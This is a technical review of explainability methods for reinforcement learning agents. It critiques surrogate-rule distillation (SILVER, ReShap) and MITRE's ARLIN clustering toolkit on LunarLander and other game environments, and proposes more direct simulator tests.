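*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the clusters and boundary points and fits the surrogate to every state in the agent's rollouts, labelled with the agent's action. Shapley values still accompany the rule as an explanation, but they play no part in building it. The method is therefore ordinary policy distillation, which means training a simple model to copy a complex one.

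This provides enough training states, but most of the new ones may lie far from any boundary. One compromise would be to keep all the states but emphasise those where the agent's top two actions nearly tie, as one of Pokou's classifiers did.

The experiments also included LunarLander, where the features are physical quantities. Each surrogate played in the agent's place, and the table gives its return as a percentage of the agent's.

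| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | About 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | About 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | About 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | About 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

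The A2C agents in the two Atari games took the same action in every recorded state, so any surrogate could copy them perfectly. Qian and colleagues treat those results as uninformative.

### A boundary for the lunar lander

Logistic regression gives each action a score, as the last layer of a network does, but it calculates the score from state features instead of hidden activations. In LunarLander, $x$ is the horizontal position, $y$ the height, $v_x$ and $v_y$ the velocities, $\theta$ the angle and $\omega$ the speed of rotation. With both legs off the ground, the surrogate for the PPO agent has these scores for the main and right engines:

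$$z_{\text{main}} = -3.41 - 4.62x - 11.5y + 5.91v_x - 61.9v_y + 3.86\theta - 7.75\omega$$

$$z_{\text{right}} = 2.95 - 10.4x - 0.643y - 20.9v_x + 10.1v_y + 42.1\theta + 44.2\omega$$

Setting them equal and solving for the vertical velocity gives the boundary:

$$v_y = -0.088 + 0.080x - 0.151y + 0.372v_x - 0.531\theta - 0.722\omega$$

The main engine scores higher when $v_y$ is below this value, meaning the lander is falling faster. For an upright lander at height 0.5, directly above the pad and with no sideways motion or rotation, the threshold is −0.164. If the lander tilts to an angle of 0.1, the threshold drops to −0.217, so the rule favors the right engine, which corrects the tilt, until the lander is falling faster.

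At the same height, the main engine ties with doing nothing at a vertical velocity of −0.128, but this isn't a decision boundary because the right engine scores higher than both there. Comparing all four scores gives the full rule for the upright lander at height 0.5:

| Vertical velocity | Action |
|---|---|
| Above −0.018 | Nothing |
| −0.018 to −0.097 | Left engine |
| −0.097 to −0.164 | Right engine |
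| Below −0.164 | Main engine |

The end of this sequence makes sense, since a fast descent calls for the main engine. The switch from left to right is strange, because nothing about a centred, upright lander favours either side. The agent may really behave this way, or the switch may be a side effect of fitting flat boundaries to a policy whose real boundaries are curved. The analyst can't tell which from the equations alone, but can put the lander in those states and see what the agent does.

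Each split in a decision tree compares one feature with a fixed number, so the tree can only approximate a sloping boundary with a series of steps. This may be one reason logistic regression did better than the tree for the PPO lander.

### Averaging action numbers

The linear surrogate treats the action's number as a quantity, predicting it from the features and rounding to the nearest action. In LunarLander, 0 means do nothing, 1 is the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the agent fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the average is 2, so the surrogate outputs the main engine. Renumbering the engines would change the surrogate even if the agent stayed the same.

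The rounding method can also change the action. In a worked example, *ReShap* rounds 6.76 up to action 7. Rounding down, as the 2025 study did, would give action 6.

Qian and colleagues call regression on action numbers "ill-posed" and attribute the crashes in LunarLander to errors that accumulate over an episode. They keep linear regression as a comparison, and its results are a good reason not to use it with more than two actions. With only two, numbered 0 and 1, it is much easier to defend, because a cut-off at 0.5 simply divides the states into two groups. For the DQN agent in CartPole, Li and colleagues report the boundary function

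$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot x - 1.09\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018$$

where $x$ and $\dot x$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. With the cart still and centred and the pole at an angle of 0.1, the action changes at an angular velocity of −0.127, when the pole is already swinging back.

Action numbers also cause a problem inside the original SILVER. For an agent without randomness, Li and colleagues compute Shapley values from the number of the chosen action. In each state, the values then add up to that number minus its average. If the agent takes actions 0 and 1 equally often, the sums are always −0.5 or 0.5, and a plane halfway between them separates the two actions. (The printed equation puts the plane at 1, beyond both groups.)

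Li and colleagues prove that every state is the same distance from this plane and present this result as a foundation for the method. But it also means the distance can't show which states are close to a change of action. Shapley values computed from action probabilities avoid this problem because their sum changes gradually as one action becomes more probable than another.

### Agreement near the boundary

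A surrogate can have high fidelity over a whole rollout and still put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded states are close to a boundary. A surrogate that matches the agent in the other 950 but in only 20 of those 50 has 97% fidelity, although it is wrong in most of the states the rule is meant to describe. Fidelity is therefore worth reporting separately for states with small and large probability margins.

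Fidelity also needs a baseline. If an agent takes one action in 80% of states, a rule that always chooses that action has 80% fidelity but describes no decision boundaries.

The most direct test compares the rule's boundary with the agent's. For the upright lander, the rule switches from the right engine to the main engine at a vertical velocity of −0.164. The analyst can hold the other features fixed and use bisection to find the velocity at which the agent makes the same switch. Repeating this at several heights and angles would show how far apart the two boundaries are, in units an engineer can interpret.

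### Return when the rule takes over

When the surrogate controls the lander, its errors can build up and take it into states that the agent never visited. For the DQN lander, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of the agent's return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary.

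Judging a surrogate by its return is sensible when choosing a controller. It is less convincing when describing an agent, because a surrogate that earns twice the agent's return is clearly not behaving like the agent. Even an equal return is weak evidence that the two behave alike. Danesh and colleagues removed every decision point from their Atari machines without lowering the score, so policies with very different boundaries can do equally well.

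CartPole may be another example. Qian and colleagues report that SILVER and ReShap rules perform similarly there, but the rules for PPO use different weights. The SILVER rule gives the pole's angle the same weight as its angular velocity, while the ReShap rule gives the angle 6.5 times as much. Differences between the trained agents could explain some of this.

The percentages also depend on the original agent's return, which is the denominator. A surrogate with a return of −294 would score about −1,470% against an agent with a return of 20, but −118% against one with a return of 250. The A2C and DQN landers were the weaker agents, so their percentages are extreme partly because their denominators are small.

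*ReShap* prints its trees cut down to a depth of three, which allows at most eight final branches, but the reported fidelity and return come from the full trees, as Qian and colleagues openly state. The results therefore don't show how well the readable version works. Testing trees at several depths would show how much return each extra level adds.

### Correlated features

Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the agent ignores. Suppose a lander is high and fast half the time and low and slow the other half, and the agent fires the main engine whenever the lander is fast. The current state is high and fast. Knowing the speed raises the average probability of firing from 0.5 to 1. Knowing the height does the same, because every high state is also a fast one. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25, although the agent never uses the height.

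The alternative is to fill in unknown features independently of the known ones. Speed then gets 0.5 and height gets 0, which is correct here. But the calculation relies on the agent's output in states that are high and slow, which never occur, and a network's output in such states may be meaningless.

Like Li and colleagues, both papers by Qian and colleagues choose the first approach to respect the correlations between features. *ReShap* adds that simply hiding features can create unfamiliar states and unreliable values. This is a fair reason, but under this approach the values describe what the features reveal about the action, not what the network responds to. The averages are also hard to estimate with 16 continuous features, because hardly any two recorded states will match exactly.

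Distorted Shapley values can change the clusters in SILVER, and therefore the states that the surrogate learns from, but in ReShap they affect only the accompanying explanation. For example, Qian and colleagues find that vertical velocity has the most influence on all three landers, followed by height for PPO and DQN, but some of the influence attributed to height could belong to velocity. Changing the height in the simulator while holding the velocity fixed would show whether the agent's action depends on height.

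### Whether people can use the rules

People can understand a rule only if they know what its features mean. The 2025 tree for the PPO agent in MsPacman chooses action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. This rule is easy to follow, but its features are outputs of a network and have no known meaning. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to use vision-language models to produce features with meanings.

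The researchers tested the tree with 30 people who had some training in reinforcement learning. Participants saw game states together with the tree, worked out its action in four trials, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The researchers also recorded response times. They conclude that their approach improves people's understanding of the agent.

But the accuracy score compares each answer with the tree's action, not the agent's. A participant could get every answer right with a tree that describes the agent badly. To measure understanding of the agent, participants would have to predict its actions in new states, some with the tree and some without it.

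*ReShap* describes a similar study with 50 people. The study's four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, which fit the 2025 tree. The new tree for the same game first checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so the answers may not show how well people understand the new tree.

Qian and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite the rules in ordinary sentences. In one example, 99.7% of the training states in a tree's final branch had the same action, and according to the generated text, the agent sees the situation as one of high certainty. That figure measures how consistently the agent chose the action across those states, but its probability margin in each state could still have been small.

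## Reading confidence, path and clusters together on one agent

ARLIN (Assured RL Model Interrogation), MITRE's open-source toolkit, computes confidence scores, a latent map, clusters and a graph of the agent's route from a single recording of the agent's steps. Tapley and colleagues built it to find an agent's weaknesses before anyone relies on it, and demonstrate it on a lunar lander that anyone can download. Because all four outputs come from the same steps, an analyst can check one against another.

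### The agent and its task

The environment is LunarLander-v2. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, each episode starts with the lander at the top centre of the screen and a random push. The agent sees the lander's position, velocity, angle and rotation speed, and whether each leg is touching the ground. At every step, the agent either does nothing or fires the left, right or main engine.

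The lander gains reward as it approaches the pad and slows down, and loses reward for tilting. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points per frame, and firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode ends when the lander crashes, comes to rest or drifts off the side of the screen.

The agent comes from Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms. Its model card, *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2*, lists one million training steps with PPO, a discount factor of 0.999 and an entropy bonus weighted at 0.01. At this discount factor, a 100-point landing bonus 300 steps away still adds 74 points to a state's value. The entropy bonus probably causes some low confidence in states where actions are equally good.

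### From 50,000 steps to a graph

MITRE's explainability tutorial applies t-SNE, with a perplexity of 500, to the policy network's activations in the 50,000 recorded steps. It then colours separate copies of the map by position within the episode, by confidence and by action, and calls the action map "decision boundaries". The borders between colours on that map show roughly where the action changes, but t-SNE distorts distances, so a point's distance from a border means little.

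As on any latent map, patches of similar confidence or of one preferred action are weak evidence of learning. A gradient in position within the episode is stronger evidence, but the lander's height also changes steadily during a descent, so a network that only preserved height would produce a similar gradient.

The toolkit groups the recorded states into 26 clusters:

- Clusters 20 and 21 contain the first states of episodes.
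- Clusters 0 to 19 contain intermediate states.
- Clusters 22 to 25 contain the last states of episodes.

Tapley and colleagues cluster with both K-means and mean shift. K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, while mean shift moves points towards denser areas and determines the number from the data. The tutorial sets the number of clusters to 20 but produces 26, which suggests that K-means made the intermediate clusters and mean shift made the others. According to MITRE's documentation, the analysis code stops with an error if a cluster contains both first and last states.

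ARLIN clusters the recorded data instead of the t-SNE coordinates that Baram and colleagues' method uses, so distortions in the t-SNE map can't affect its graph. But the analyst chooses which recorded quantities to cluster on, and if these include reward or value, the clusters will differ in average reward or value partly because that quantity was used to form them.

ARLIN then builds an SAMDP, a graph of moves between clusters. It can label each edge with the action the agent took during that move, and it can show only the most common moves or only the routes into a chosen cluster. The labelled action may not have caused the move. A falling lander has momentum, so it may cross into the next cluster whichever engine it fires in the final frame before the crossing.

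The recording contains 50,000 states, but few of them are in the clusters at either end of the graph. If episodes last 250 steps on average, there are only 200 first states and 200 last states. The four terminal clusters would share those 200 last states, so a rare kind of failure might appear only a few times.

### What a cluster's average confidence hides

Tapley and colleagues define confidence as the highest probability in the action distribution. For a cluster $k$ with $n_k$ states, the average confidence is

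$$\bar c_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{s \in k} \max_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

With four actions, both the score and its average range from 0.25 to 1. Three invented clusters of 100 states show how much the average can leave out.

| Cluster | Average confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Every state has 0.8 for the left engine | 0.80 | 0 |
| 60 states have 1.0 and 40 have 0.5, all for the left engine | 0.80 | 0.24 |
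| 50 states have 0.8 for the left engine and 50 have 0.8 for the right | 0.80 | 0 |

The standard deviation distinguishes the middle cluster from the other two, but not those two from each other. A decision boundary runs through the bottom cluster, and finding it requires counting the preferred actions.

A larger variance in confidence doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, though Tapley and colleagues suggest that it probably does. If every state in a cluster has a confidence of 0.4, the variance is zero, but an agent that samples its actions will depart from its top choice 60% of the time, compared with 20% in the middle cluster of the table. Neither percentage is a rate of mistakes, because the other actions may be just as good.

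The average also gives more weight to episodes that stay in the cluster longer. Suppose nine landers each pass through a cluster in 10 steps with a confidence of 0.6, while a tenth hovers there for 270 steps with a confidence of 0.95. The hovering lander raises the average over steps to 0.86, whereas weighting each episode equally gives about 0.64.

### Where the lander starts

Clusters 20 and 21 are the two groups of starting states, and cluster 21 has lower average confidence and value. Tapley and colleagues conclude that cluster 21 is a worse place to start, and MITRE's tutorial adds that episodes starting there may be more likely to fail.

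Every episode starts in the same place, so the two clusters probably differ in the direction or strength of the random push. A lower value predicts a lower return, but the lander might still land safely after using more fuel to correct its course. An analyst can settle this with the existing recording by following each episode to its end and comparing the success rates and returns of the two clusters.

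### A correction near the ground

Cluster 9 has fairly high confidence, a negative average reward and an average value near zero. Tapley and colleagues infer that it is a late corrective manoeuvre, in which the agent accepts a small loss to make a successful landing possible. Screenshots from the cluster show the lander to one side of the landing flags, and the researchers describe it as trying to move left to get between them.

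The low value is harder to explain than they suggest, because the largest single reward comes at the very end of an episode. If a safe landing were certain and 100 steps away, its bonus alone would add 90 points to the value. Their explanation, that a low value means the episode is nearly over and little reward remains to be earned, leaves out this bonus. An average near zero could mean that the value network predicts a substantial chance of failure, that its estimates are too low, or that the cluster mixes promising states with hopeless ones. Comparing the estimates with the returns that followed would help narrow this down.

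Screenshots can't settle the question, partly because ARLIN renders only ten states per cluster by default. If a fifth of the cluster's states showed something else, ten random screenshots would miss them all 11% of the time. Screenshots also can't show whether the lander needed to correct its course. To test that, the analyst could reset the simulator to states from cluster 9, briefly prevent the correction, and see whether the lander still lands.

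### Two kinds of success and two kinds of failure

Clusters 22 and 25 both represent successful landings and have similar averages. MITRE's tutorial infers that cluster 25 is the rarer kind because its variance is lower, which it says usually indicates a smaller cluster. But variance is a poor measure of cluster size, since a thousand identical landings would have zero variance. Every state already has a cluster label, so the analyst can count the states in each cluster instead.

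Clusters 23 and 24 are failures. In cluster 23, both the value and the reward are low, and the screenshots show the lander hitting the ground hard. Tapley and colleagues call this an expected failure. In cluster 24, the value is high but the reward is low, and the lander leaves the screen without landing or crashing. They call this an unexpected failure.

Comparing value with reward makes sense here because the return from the last step is just that step's reward. The same comparison would be misleading in an intermediate cluster, where value includes all the later rewards but the average reward covers only one step.

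Cluster 24 is the clearest weakness found in the analysis. The observation includes the horizontal position, so the network had the information needed to predict the exit. Training may have included too few such exits for it to learn how much they reduce the return. An analyst could place the lander at a series of positions approaching the edge, give it an outward velocity, and compare the value estimates with the actual returns. If the estimates stayed high at every position, they could not be used to detect this failure in advance.

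For cluster 23, we need to check when the value estimate fell. A low estimate in the last frame is useless as a warning if it fell only once the crash was unavoidable. Plotting the estimate over the last hundred steps before each crash would show how early it fell and whether the agent still had time to recover.

### The inference that MITRE tested in the simulator

The graph shows recorded moves into the crash cluster, 23, from six other clusters. The agent made these moves after firing the main engine in cluster 7, the right engine in clusters 0, 8 and 16, or the left engine in clusters 11 and 12. MITRE's *Adversarial Tutorial* describes trials in which researchers let the agent play normally until it entered one of these six clusters, then made it take the action listed for that cluster. The agent ended in cluster 23 in 90% of trials.

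This is stronger evidence than a plot because the researchers changed the agent's actions and observed the result. The figure still needs to be compared with how often the agent reaches cluster 23 without interference, and with how often it gets there when forced to take a different action in the same six clusters. If almost any forced action leads to a crash, the trials show that those clusters are dangerous but not that the graph identified the right actions.

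The main-engine route is the most surprising because firing that engine normally slows a fall. In the original recording, the agent may have been trying to prevent a crash that was about to happen anyway. We can't tell from an overall rate of 90% whether the main engine contributed, so each route needs its own trials.

The other inferences rest on averages, plots and screenshots from the recording.

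| Inference | Evidence | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in cluster 21 are worse | Lower average confidence and value | Compare the outcomes of recorded episodes |
| Cluster 9 is a late correction | Averages and screenshots | Prevent the correction and see whether the lander still lands |
| Cluster 25 is a rarer success than cluster 22 | Lower variance | Count the states |
| Cluster 23 is an expected failure | Averages and screenshots | Check when the value fell |
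| Cluster 24 is an unexpected failure | Averages and screenshots | Vary the lander's position near the edge |
| Certain actions lead to cluster 23 | The graph, and trials with forced actions | Force other actions in the same clusters |

*Exploiting explainability for reinforcement learning model assurance* (Tapley and Weissman, June 2024) also showed that an attacker can use ARLIN's outputs to reduce an agent's performance while limiting how detectable the attack is. The public code last changed in February 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ARLIN*, a record of the repository from April 2025.

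### Four combinations of confidence and value

Tapley and colleagues interpret cluster 9 from its high confidence and low value. There are four combinations of high or low confidence with high or low value, and each has more than one possible explanation.

| Confidence | Value | Possible explanations | Measurement that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The landing is easy; one wrong action would ruin it; the value estimate is too high | Compare the value with actual returns, then force other actions |
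| High | Low | The agent is making a necessary correction; a crash is unavoidable; the agent strongly prefers a bad action | Try every action from the same saved state |
| Low | High | Several actions are equally good; one of the likely actions is worse; the value estimate is too high | Force each likely action, and compare the value with actual returns |
| Low | Low | The agent needs more training; the state is difficult; no action makes any difference | Try every action, then train further from these states |

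"High" and "low" should be relative to states at a similar stage of the descent, since value covers only the rewards still to come, and these change as the lander descends. Plotting individual states before averaging them is also safer. If half of a cluster has a confidence of 0.95 and a value of 200, and the other half has 0.45 and −100, the averages are 0.70 and 50, which aren't close to those of any state in the cluster.

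**High confidence and high value** together look the most reassuring, but the agent also estimated high value before the failures in cluster 24, so the estimate can be badly wrong. The analyst should first compare the estimate with the returns that followed. If they agree, the analyst can force other actions and measure how much the return drops. A large drop would make the state critical, even though the agent handles it well.

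**High confidence and low value.** Suppose the agent strongly prefers the main engine in a state with a low value. The analyst can run the simulator test for critical states, forcing each action in turn for a short time. These invented average returns show how the explanations would differ:

| Explanation | Nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary correction | −80 | −60 | 40 | −70 |
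| Unavoidable crash | −120 | −118 | −121 | −119 |
| Preference for a bad action | −80 | 60 | −90 | −70 |

The middle row shows only that this agent can't recover. A better controller might recover, as Remman and colleagues found when their planner turned a lander's crash into a successful landing. It is worth trying a planner or another trained agent from the same state before calling a crash unavoidable.

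**Low confidence and high value.** A lander high above the pad might give probabilities of 0.35 to doing nothing, 0.33 to the left engine, 0.30 to the right engine and 0.02 to the main engine. Its confidence is 0.35, close to the minimum of 0.25 for four actions. If the three likely actions lead to average returns of 231, 229 and 230, the low confidence is harmless because the actions are about equally good. If the returns are 240, 150 and 235, firing the left engine gives up 90 points of return compared with doing nothing, and a sampling agent would do it about a third of the time. A greedy agent would avoid it, but only because 0.35 is slightly higher than 0.33.

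This test needs enough runs to distinguish actions with equal average returns from actions whose average returns differ slightly. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 60 points, 100 runs per action leave a standard error of about 8.5 points in the difference between two actions, so a true difference of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. The forced action should also last for several frames, since one frame of engine fire may have almost no effect in any state.

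In a state with **low confidence and low value**, every action may lead to the same poor return. The agent then has no reason to prefer one, and it is more useful to ask how it got there. The graph can help by showing which clusters come earlier on the route. If some actions do much better than others, the agent has failed to learn the difference between them, and further training from those states can help show why. A quick rise in returns would suggest that the agent lacked practice, but if returns stayed low, the state could be difficult or the training method unsuitable.
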